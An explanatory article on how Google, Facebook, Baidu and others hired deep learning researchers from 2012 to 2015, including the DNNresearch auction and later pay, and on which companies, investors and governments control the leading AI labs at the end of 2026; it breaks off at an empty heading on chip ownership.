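# Did the 2012–2015 hiring of deep learning researchers decide who controls frontier AI?

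## Which researchers and labs did technology firms take on between 2012 and 2015?

Between 2012 and 2015, Google, Facebook, Baidu and a few other technology firms took on much of the small community of researchers who knew how to train deep neural networks, the basis of mainstream AI today. They hired some directly and gained others by buying their companies. Some people think this gave the firms a lead that determined who controls the most capable AI today. Others think the cost of computing would have left control with a few rich organisations regardless of who employed the researchers.

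### Background

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and each link between units has a number called a weight. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples. After each example, an algorithm compares the output with the desired one and adjusts the weights, working from the last layer back to the first. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The trained weights make up the model, and anyone who has a copy can run it and change it.

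Training mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, so it runs faster on chips that do many multiplications at once. Graphics chips, or GPUs, do this well because drawing three-dimensional scenes needs the same arithmetic. "Compute" means the capacity to do such calculations, or the chips that supply it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near that level.

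AI researchers had largely given up on neural networks by the early 1970s, according to the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues revived the field in the 1980s by showing how to train networks with several layers, and Yann LeCun, who worked with Hinton in Toronto, made such networks good at reading handwritten numbers. Neural networks still could not consistently beat rival methods. Hsu writes that they lacked very large datasets and cheap GPUs that programmers could use for more than graphics, both of which came from outside AI.

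### AlexNet

Both came together in 2012 in a contest called ImageNet, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A program's error rate was the share of photographs for which its five best guesses did not include the right label. No team had entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the best error rate in those years was 25.8 per cent. The only deep learning entry in 2012 was the network now called AlexNet, from Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever at the University of Toronto. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training data, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

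*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network of 60 million weights that took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Lack of experience, rather than cost or secrecy, kept others from doing the same. The Toronto group put its GPU code online, but Krizhevsky had written that code himself and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Few students elsewhere had learned such skills, because their teachers thought the approach was a dead end. A leading computer vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. Hsu notes, however, that a GPU-trained network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland had won four image contests in 2011, on smaller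 sets of pictures.

The shortage of people who could repeat AlexNet was also brief. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists every team's results, and in 2013 nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat an error rate of 16.4 per cent. One of the nine was a consultant, Andrew Howard, whose *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) reported an error of 13.55 per cent. A competent team could therefore repeat the 2012 result by the time most of the deals below went through, so the firms were more likely paying for people who might make the next advance.

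### The hires and purchases

In 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, helped Google set up a project called Google Brain. Its best-known network learned to recognise cats and human faces from ten million YouTube images without human help. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), that result led Google to hire specialists and buy start-ups.

One of the start-ups was DNNresearch, which Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had incorporated in 2012 and which Google bought at auction. Vision Systems Design's *Google buys into neural nets* (2013) describes the arrangements for the three, and the machine learning researcher Mikio Braun dates the purchase to March 2013 in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*. Buying a company mainly to employ its people is called an acqui-hire. Google made a much larger one in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind,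 a London start-up with no product on the market, for more than $400 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). Later that year DeepMind recruited the founders of two companies that had grown out of the University of Oxford, according to the university's announcement.

Facebook and Baidu, the Chinese search company, instead built labs around well-known researchers. Facebook's lab had sites in New York, London and Menlo Park from the start, according to AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013). LeCun explained why he joined in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. Baidu already had a deep learning lab in Beijing under Kai Yu when Baidu (2014) announced that Ng would be its chief scientist, in charge of research in Beijing and Silicon Valley.

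Smaller purchases followed. Twitter bought Madbits and Whetlab, as it reported in *Increasing our investment in machine learning*. McNulty (2014), in *Twitter Jumps on Image Recognition Bandwagon, Acquires Madbits*, and the University of Toronto's *Twitter buys Whetlab, artificial intelligence and machine learning startup* identify the people behind the deals. McNulty also reports that Pinterest bought the image recognition company Visual Graph, and that Yahoo bought two others, IQ Engines and LookFlow. Apple came late, buying two start-ups in quick succession in the autumn of 2015 (Vanian, 2015, *Why Apple just bought an artificial intelligence startup*; IBTimes UK, *Apple acquires Perceptio to expand its presence in artificial intelligence*).

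| Date | Move | Who moved, and from where | What the firm offered besides money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Google sets up Google Brain | Andrew Ng, Stanford | 1,000 computers with 16 processors each; YouTube images | MIT Technology Review |
| 2012–2013 | Baidu opens its Beijing deep learning lab | Kai Yu, who had spent six years at NEC Labs America | Clusters of graphics chips | MIT Technology Review, Baidu |
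| March 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch | Geoffrey Hinton (part-time), Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, University of Toronto | Much larger models; time for Hinton's university research; academic freedom for his students | Vision Systems Design, MIT Technology Review |
| December 2013 | Facebook founds its AI lab | Yann LeCun (part-time), New York University; his colleague Rob Fergus also accepted a job | A new lab to direct; a base in New York; a continuing university post | NYU Center for Data Science, MIT Technology Review |
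| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | About 50 staff in London, among them founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Google's computing infrastructure | MIT Technology Review, Braun |
| May 2014 | Baidu opens its Silicon Valley AI Lab | Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, Stanford; Bryan Catanzaro, formerly of Nvidia | Cheap GPU systems; a "porous" lab that shares ideas with outsiders | MIT Technology Review |
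| July 2014 | Twitter buys Madbits | Founders Clément Farabet and Louis-Alexandre Etezad-Heydari | A stated policy, as of 2016, of sharing research | McNulty, Twitter |
| October 2014 | Google DeepMind recruits from Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory | Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas (both part-time), Edward Grefenstette, Karl Moritz Hermann and three doctoral students; Vision Factory's Andrew Zisserman, Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg; all with Oxford ties | Split posts; a seven-figure gift to two Oxford departments; student internships | University of Oxford |
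| June 2015 | Twitter buys Whetlab | Five principals, among them Jasper Snoek, Kevin Swersky, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams; some had studied under Hinton | As for Madbits | University of Toronto, Twitter |
| October 2015 | Apple buys VocalIQ and Perceptio | VocalIQ's team in Cambridge, England; Nicolas Pinto and Zak Stone, founders of Perceptio in San Francisco | Nothing made public | Vanian, IBTimes UK |

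Microsoft and Amazon, both large employers, barely appear in a list of deals. Microsoft mostly recruited people individually, and Amazon set up a machine learning lab with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore under Ralf Herbrich, who had worked at Microsoft and Facebook.

Computing power and data were a large part of the attraction. Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, recalled the pitch to Hinton: "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Ng told The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) that technology firms in general could offer computing power and large data sets. Because firms were already using compute to recruit, who hired whom partly reflects who owned data centres, which makes it harder to settle what concentrated AI. But the need for compute did not yet shut universities out. In 2013 Coates led a Stanford team that roughly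 matched the Google Brain network with $20,000 of equipment, a fiftieth of the cost, using off-the-shelf Nvidia chips. Ng planned to build on that approach at Baidu, which had set aside $300 million over five years for the lab and an adjacent development office. He wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the lab by the end of 2015; Time's *Chinese Search Giant Baidu Moves Into Google's Backyard* gave the figure for the whole centre as 200.

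Senior researchers also negotiated over where they would live and whether they could keep teaching. Facebook first called LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, for advice on getting into deep learning. LeCun said he would not leave New York University or New York, and suggested other people. He repeated the condition to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, by phone. Facebook agreed and put the lab up the street from his university office. Hinton, Blunsom and de Freitas also divided their time between a company and a university, so several of the best-known early hires continued to supervise students who were free to work for anyone.

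Freedom to publish helped firms attract researchers, but it had limits. Google's agreement with Toronto protected the research autonomy of Hinton's students, and firms commonly promised staff that they could write papers. The Economist found, however, that firms kept many profitable findings to themselves. Apple would not even discuss why it had bought its start-ups.

### How much of the field did they hold?

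Nobody counted the experts in deep learning, and estimates from the time differ several-fold because people defined the field differently. Bengio thought there were about 50 in the world, many of them still graduate students, and about a dozen of them at DeepMind. Braun put the number of people who had mastered the technology at DeepMind's level in the low hundreds. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014) that Microsoft alone had gone from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years, which is more than Bengio's estimate for the whole world. Norvig, who was speaking before the DeepMind purchase and about machine learning as a whole, said only that Google employed between 5 and 50 per cent of the leading experts.

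On Bengio's count, DeepMind's dozen and the three from DNNresearch gave Google 15 of 50, or 30 per cent, excluding Google Brain. On Braun's looser count, if "low hundreds" means 300, Microsoft's 70 and DeepMind's 50 together make up 40 per cent. A fair guess from these rough figures is that all the firms together employed between a third and two thirds of the important researchers in early 2014, and that Google employed more of the most sought-after ones than any other firm.

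Bengio was the most prominent researcher who did not join a company. MIT Technology Review counted him, Hinton and LeCun as the three originators of deep learning, and he was the only one of them who had not taken a company post. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he said. He had still begun to receive industry grants, and he planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year.

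Teams outside the big firms also did well in the ImageNet contests. Matthew Zeiler won the 2013 classification task for his own start-up, Clarifai. In 2014, among teams using only the contest's data, Google won classification, Oxford won the task of locating a single object, and the National University of Singapore won object detection. But firms soon recruited some of the university competitors. Two of the eight people on Google's 2014 team, Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, had competed for Berkeley and New York University a year earlier. Both members of Oxford's winning team, Simonyan and Zisserman, were among DeepMind's recruits that October.

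### Contemporary worries about a corner

Some researchers were alarmed at the time. In December 2013 Zuckerberg came to a workshop at NIPS, one of the field's two main conferences, with guards at the door. Explain My Data's *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), a blog post written with the researcher Alex Rubinsteyn, complained of rumours of secret acquisitions and predicted that reproducible research would decline if academics did not defend their culture. Max Welling, who had co-chaired the conference, answered that industry paid for research and gave students good jobs, and that the field might need industry's data and computers to make its next leap. But he was worried too, because nobody outside Facebook could check the face recognition system Zuckerberg had just boasted of, and because grant reviewers kept asking him why they should fund work that Google could do with far more resources.

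By 2016 The Economist was reporting fears that Google could establish something close to an "intellectual monopoly". Anthony Goldbloom, of the data science company Kaggle, compared Google's concentration of talent to that of the Manhattan Project.

Braun was less impressed. In his 15 years or so of following the field, companies such as WhizBang! Labs and BIOwulf had hired bright people with a promise of interesting work, and such ventures had often closed within a few years because nobody attended to the business. He also thought DeepMind's demonstration, a program that learned to play video games from the screen, was close to what others had already published. His first doubt fits Google poorly, since its search business could fund a research lab for a long time. Within about two years, DeepMind also had a program that beat a world champion at Go.

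A better reason to doubt that firms cornered the market is that the supply of deep learning researchers was growing fast, and a buyer can corner a market only while supply is fixed. The ImageNet contest grew from 24 teams in 2013 to 36 in 2014, and nearly all of them used the kind of network that only one team had entered in 2012. But Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that firms were eating the "seed corn" by hiring the teachers who would train the next generation. Uber had hired 40 of the 140 staff of his university's robotics engineering centre in 2015. Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University of Washington, said that companies were trying to hire his students before they graduated.

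## How did the DNNresearch auction work, and what has happened to researchers' pay since?

Google won the auction for DNNresearch in December 2012, three months before the sale became public. It paid $44 million for a company with three staff, no products and a website that showed only a name. Google also got the technology behind AlexNet, but most of that was already public, so nearly all of the money was for the people, an average of $14.7 million each.

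### The bidding

Baidu made the first offer. According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, by the journalist Metz (2021), Kai Yu of Baidu, who knew Hinton from academic workshops, emailed him days after the AlexNet paper appeared. A Baidu vice-president then offered $12 million for Hinton and his two students to work there for a few years. Hinton came close to accepting, but other companies were also calling, including two of Baidu's big American rivals. He asked Baidu whether he could seek more offers first, and Baidu agreed.

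The three formed a company because they expected technology firms to pay much more for a business than for a few new employees. Hinton later said they would pay ten times as much, according to *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, TeamDay's summary of his 2025 public conversation with the Google engineer Jeff Dean. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could hire a professional negotiator, who might anger the buyers, or hold an auction. Hinton recalls that a colleague who was an expert on auctions recommended one because several companies were interested and nobody knew what the three were worth.

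Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a start-up that was two years old at the time, took part in the auction. Hinton ran it from his hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the NIPS conference was meeting, and did not tell the bidders who their rivals were. Companies bid by email. After each bid, the others had an hour from the email's timestamp to raise the price by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the last bidder would win. Microsoft complained beforehand that the bids would go to a Gmail account, which Google could in principle read, but it bid anyway.

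DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price climbed towards $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million, leaving Baidu and Google. At $24 million an executive in Beijing took over Baidu's bidding from Yu. The price rose to $35 million, with most bids arriving a minute or two before the deadline. Hinton cut the time allowed for each new bid to half an hour. Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, he suspended the auction so that he could sleep. The next day he emailed the bidders to say that the auction was over.

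### Why Hinton stopped at $44 million

Hinton stopped the auction while Baidu and Google, the last two bidders, were still competing, so the most that either would have paid is unknown. The final bids Metz lists are $43 million and $44 million, which means Baidu must have offered at least $43 million. Google's bidders thought Hinton was joking when he said he was stopping.

Metz writes that Hinton later admitted he had wanted to sell to Google all along. He had spent the summer of 2012 there with Dean as a "64-year-old intern" (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). During the week of the auction, Dean and Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, took Hinton and his two students to dinner, mainly to assess the students, whom they had never met.

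Hinton described the decision a little differently on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's podcast, *Machine Learning*. He said that $44 million was so much that the three could not imagine any use for more, and that they "then became much more concerned about who we worked for". Working in a pleasant group with Dean mattered more to him than a higher price. A back injury also kept him from flying, so he could not easily have got to China, and Yu had guessed that he would choose an American company for that reason. The two accounts are consistent if Hinton preferred Google from the start but was unwilling to give up a large sum to work there.

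In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said he wanted several million dollars to make sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never be homeless. He could not earn that as an academic, and an online course he taught had made almost nothing, so he concluded that he would have to sell himself to a big company. Baidu's first offer came to $4 million each if the three split it evenly, which might already have been enough.

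Hinton therefore seems to have joined a company because of the money, but chosen Google for other reasons. The rival bids mainly raised what Google had to pay. Baidu was willing to pay about as much and still lost, because Google had colleagues Hinton liked and offices he could reach. The early hiring did not depend only on which company could spend the most on researchers.

Metz also argues that the auction was the "starting gun" for the contest that followed. Yu believed that Baidu's leaders had learned from it how important deep learning would be. Facebook and Baidu both set up prominent labs within 18 months, but Facebook had not taken part in the auction, and both firms could read the AlexNet paper. They would probably have started hiring without the auction, though Baidu might have done so more slowly.

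### Pay in 2015 and 2016

Google paid at least $8 million per person when it bought DeepMind a year later. That was less than it paid for each of the three from Toronto, although DeepMind's staff included many people less well known than Hinton. Neither figure is a good measure of ordinary pay, because the money went to the companies' owners. A more useful source is a list of salaries from February 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and through OpenAI's own posts.

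OpenAI was then a two-month-old nonprofit lab, and Musk was one of its backers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote to Musk for advice on what to offer new staff and included what he had heard about pay elsewhere.

| Who | Employer | Pay per year | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus stock in companies backed by Y Combinator | OpenAI's own terms |
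| Later recruits | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus that could go up or down | OpenAI's own terms |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total | Offer, second-hand; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Apple recruits, not named | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock | Offers, second-hand |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock | Current pay, second-hand |
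| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock | Current pay, second-hand |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million | Spoken offer, with no letter |

Only the OpenAI figures come from the employer. Brockman probably heard most of the others from the researchers, who had a reason to quote high figures while negotiating. But he was using the list to set offers, so he had a reason to leave out figures he did not believe.

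Facebook's verbal offer to Zaremba was five times DeepMind's offer to Schulman, though both men joined the same small lab instead. There was evidently no going rate for researchers, and pay depended heavily on which companies happened to want a person and how hard that person bargained.

Top pay had not obviously risen since 2012. If Baidu's "few years" meant three, its first offer to Hinton's group was worth about $1.3 million per person per year, close to the figure for Zaremba. But by 2016, firms were paying large sums to researchers much less famous than Hinton. They competed even for interns. Google paid interns about $11,000 a month in total and Facebook paid $9,000 plus free housing. Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost a candidate by offering $9,000 without housing.

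OpenAI faced that competition as a nonprofit when it tried to recruit Tulloch. He was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. OpenAI's standard package for new recruits was $300,000 with a full bonus, 62 per cent less than he was earning at Facebook. Brockman asked whether OpenAI should hold to its offer and take Tulloch only if he was excited enough to accept the loss. Within a day, Musk replied "Let's go higher" and added that OpenAI could revisit the pay of existing staff if it had to.

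### Why pay rose

One cause was the small number of people the labs considered good enough. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that a new lab could attract many of the "top ~50" researchers, the same number that Yoshua Bengio had given for deep learning experts in the whole world. Brockman thought OpenAI lacked two scientists at the very top of the field, Goodfellow and DeepMind's Alex Graves. When companies want particular people, a larger supply of graduates does not help them much, at least until some of the graduates become as good. The price of DNNresearch doubled after Microsoft left the auction, which suggests that two determined bidders are enough to push the price up.

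The labs also thought a single researcher could make a very large difference. Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016 that AI still lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He thought large computing clusters were well worth having, but less important.

Labs now spend far more on computing than they did then, which can also raise researchers' pay. A method that cuts training costs by 5 per cent saves $50,000 for a lab that spends $1 million on training and $50 million for one that spends $1 billion, although the researcher's work is the same. High pay at a large lab is therefore weak evidence that people matter more than compute, since the pay may be high because the lab spends so much on compute.

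Acqui-hires pushed up the largest sums by bypassing firms' salary scales. A company that pays one new employee ten times the usual salary can expect colleagues to ask for more. If it buys that person's start-up instead, it can make a one-time payment to them as an owner and leave its salaries unchanged. OpenAI's emails show how quickly a rise can spread when a lab doesn't have this option. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and he proposed a rise for everyone. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding salary of $175,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers.

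Shares can let an employer pay more than its salary scale allows, but OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had none of its own. It instead offered stock connected with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, or stock in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Staff would have to wait about eight years to sell the Y Combinator stock, so Brockman reduced its expected value by 20 per cent for each year of waiting, which leaves about a sixth. He therefore counted stock that might eventually be worth $750,000 as equal to a $125,000 bonus, though he admitted that it was hard to value exactly. Musk had objected in November 2015 that paying nonprofit staff in Y Combinator stock confused their incentives, but he later accepted stock as an option.

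### From buying start-ups to licensing them

In 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas through a different kind of deal. It agreed to license technology from Character.AI, the chatbot start-up they had founded after leaving Google, for a reported $2.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). The two had helped to build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, and Shazeer had left in frustration because the company was slow to turn it into a product.

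In a deal of this kind, the larger company licenses a start-up's technology and hires the people it wants, but does not buy the start-up. This can serve much the same purpose as an acqui-hire. The reported payment in the Character.AI deal was about 60 times the price of DNNresearch, but researchers' pay did not rise nearly as much. Character.AI had a popular product, and the payment covered its technology as well as the return of its founders. Kahn writes that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, an estimate that neither Google nor Shazeer has confirmed.

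Google has also had to counter very large offers from rivals, especially Meta's Superintelligence Lab. It has given some Google DeepMind researchers special stock options that vest, or become theirs to keep, sooner than usual. Earlier vesting makes Google's offers more attractive, but it also means researchers can leave sooner without losing the options.

Labs that compete with Google can also attract researchers with shares that may rise more in value. In June 2026 investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public within months, and Kahn thought this could bring some staff "generational wealth" even by the standards of people who were already rich. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is so large that its shares are unlikely to multiply in value in the same way. In 2012, by contrast, offering shares was a disadvantage. DeepMind had only its own shares to offer Hinton, and it dropped out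 of the auction against companies with cash.

### Did high pay keep people in place?

Hinton stayed at Google for about ten years and left at 75, mostly because he wanted to retire. Sutskever left within three years to help found OpenAI. Google tried to keep him, and Brockman mentioned "the numbers they threw at Ilya" in his email, so money was evidently not enough to make him stay. Schulman and Zaremba also chose OpenAI over the offers Brockman listed, although Zaremba's was more than four times the founding salary.

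These cases probably make pay look less effective than it was. The emails are mostly about people whom OpenAI had persuaded or hoped to persuade, with little about those who never considered leaving. Brockman mentioned one, Graves, whom he called a "DeepMind loyalist". Tulloch's hesitation suggests that a high salary could at least delay someone's departure. Pay may have kept many researchers at Google and Facebook without keeping the few who left to start a rival.

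More recent moves do not suggest that higher pay has made researchers stay longer. Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI, about two years after the licensing deal. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's work on proteins, said he was going to Anthropic. Neither gave a reason in public. Kahn doubts it was money, since Shazeer was already very rich and Jumper had never seemed to care much about it. Kahn thinks Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity. This is a journalist's judgement of other people's motives, but it resembles Hinton's explanation of why he stopped the auction.

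Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the Monday after the two announcements. Kahn attributes the fall to the departures. Stock markets were falling around the world at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the departures contributed.

People have also moved back and forth between rivals. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and had left again by June. A company that hires someone like this gets a year or two of work and perhaps some knowledge of how a competitor does things, whereas the firms hiring from 2012 to 2015 may have thought they would keep scarce experts for the long term.

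### Nonprofits and universities

OpenAI's founders expected to pay less than companies did. A draft of their launch announcement contained the words "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and they hoped that researchers would care more about the mission. This worked with the founding team, many of whom gave up much larger sums. But the lab raised its salaries the day after it opened, and ten weeks later Musk told Brockman to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people. To recruit on its mission, a nonprofit also needed very rich backers.

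Universities had less money, and some had also been slow to hire these researchers. For years, Toronto refused Hinton's requests to hire a second professor to work with him. Around the time of the auction, his computer science department turned down Russ Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students, because the other AI researchers thought neural networks already had their share of posts. Salakhutdinov took a job in Toronto's statistics department instead, and Carnegie Mellon University later hired him away. Hinton recalls that it offered him tenure. Toronto's hiring priorities were at least as much to blame for his departure as pay.

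Once companies were offering millions, universities could seldom compete for researchers who wanted that much money. Sven Dickinson, the University of Toronto's head of computer science, called the DNNresearch sale "a great opportunity for the department" in the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. The university kept Hinton part-time, but it lost Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who might have become professors and trained their own students.

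## Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI early in the year, run large labs with weaker models. Chinese developers publish the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the leading ones. Of the five American companies, only Google and Meta (then Facebook) were prominent in the hiring of 2012 to 2015. This ranking of labs omits the cloud companies, which own large shares of Anthropic and OpenAI and nearly all the computers those two use.

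### Five kinds of control

Control of a lab means the power to decide what it trains, releases or stops. That power can come from several places:

- Votes and ownership: shareholders with votes can elect directors, who can replace the chief executive. Shares without votes bring a claim on the company's value but little formal say.
- Weights: a lab can keep a model's weights secret or let other people have copies.
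- Compute: a lab needs chips for research, for training and for serving customers, and whoever owns the chips can set terms or rent them to someone else.
- Key staff: the people who know how to build the next model can refuse to work on it, or leave.
- State power: a government can restrict the sale of chips, shut a lab out of public contracts or take it to court.

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, control is split between the co-founders and a trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the trust elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). None of those shares has a vote,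 and they generally gain one only if Amazon or Google sells them to an unconnected buyer.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so it decides who may use the model, but it relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach many of its customers. Sales through their cloud services brought in about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The three companies keep a fee, can see Anthropic's prices and sell AI of their own.

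Anthropic also rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Amazon and Google, to which it has promised at least $231 billion over the next decade. It warned investors that cloud providers might put their own needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested. Its third big supplier is SpaceX, from which it rents all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but finding enough available chips in three months might be harder.

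Employees other than the founders get a special class of shares with votes on only a few matters. They have more influence because they can join a rival, as John Jumper did when he left Google for Anthropic.

The US government has strong powers over AI labs, but courts can limit how it uses them. The Department of War applied a supply-chain designation to Anthropic, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a federal court in northern California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

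The founders and directors have most of the say over decisions such as whether to release a new model. Amazon and Google could badly harm Anthropic by withholding chips, but they would also damage an investment worth about $308 billion. Their influence is probably greatest when a contract comes up for renewal or when chips are short and they must choose whom to supply.

### Who owns the leading labs

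Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called it a record. But the 980 million shares on offer were only about 7 per cent of the company, roughly a quarter of Amazon and Google's combined stake.

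Those two had put in about $51 billion, so their paper gain at the offer price was about $260 billion. Google's share includes $10 billion from a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia also bought shares in that sale. Amazon holds notes that it could exchange for more shares, raising its stake to 23.6 per cent, but it can do so only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent. It chose not to waive that limit for the listing. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

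In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 per cent stake. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and current and former staff and other investors had 47 per cent, according to The American Bazaar. The Foundation controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, although its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

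Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49 per cent of its profits before the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. A commentary on bubbles.town about Microsoft's accounts still put its stake at about 27 per cent at the end of March 2026. The stake may be lower now, because OpenAI arranged that month to raise $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion. If all the money buys new shares and Microsoft takes none of them, a 27 per cent stake would shrink to about 23 per cent.

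Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and also relies on it as a major customer. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft therefore has to worry about losing OpenAI's business, and each company depends on the other. OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead.

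Google owns all of Google DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta in the same way. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little power over what Google and Meta build. Musk runs SpaceX, including the former xAI.

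### The change at Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind, which he had led since before Google bought it. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with more time for long-term strategy and for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

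Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he is a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive himself. The lab that Google bought in 2014 now looks more like an ordinary division. Google could legally have made that change at any time after the purchase, but it left a founder in charge for 12 years.

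That summer, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, and Noam Shazeer and Jumper had just left Google. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent on news of the reshuffle. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, compute and distribution to compete, and the later release of Gemini 4 lent his claim some support.

Jeff Dean, who had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Google, left on the same day after 27 years. He and three other Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that working outside a public company would let them make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. His announcement, which Jacobs reprinted in *Radical Reads*, nevertheless names Alphabet among the investors. Jacobs's own firm co-led the funding.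 Alphabet will also supply cloud computing, so Google's position with Discovery Loop is close to its position with Anthropic.

### Downloadable models and China

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. A lab that does this permanently gives up control of the published copies, since it cannot recall them, but it still decides what to train next. Users still need chips, and running a large model for many customers takes a lot of them, so much of the benefit goes to people with access to a data centre.

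Governments strongly influence Chinese labs through the supply of those chips. The United States restricts exports of the best ones, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD have sold China versions designed to stay within the limits. Chinese firms also buy chips from Huawei and can rent computers abroad. Their total is uncertain because Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, does not include smuggled chips in its figures for China.

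### Who owns the chips

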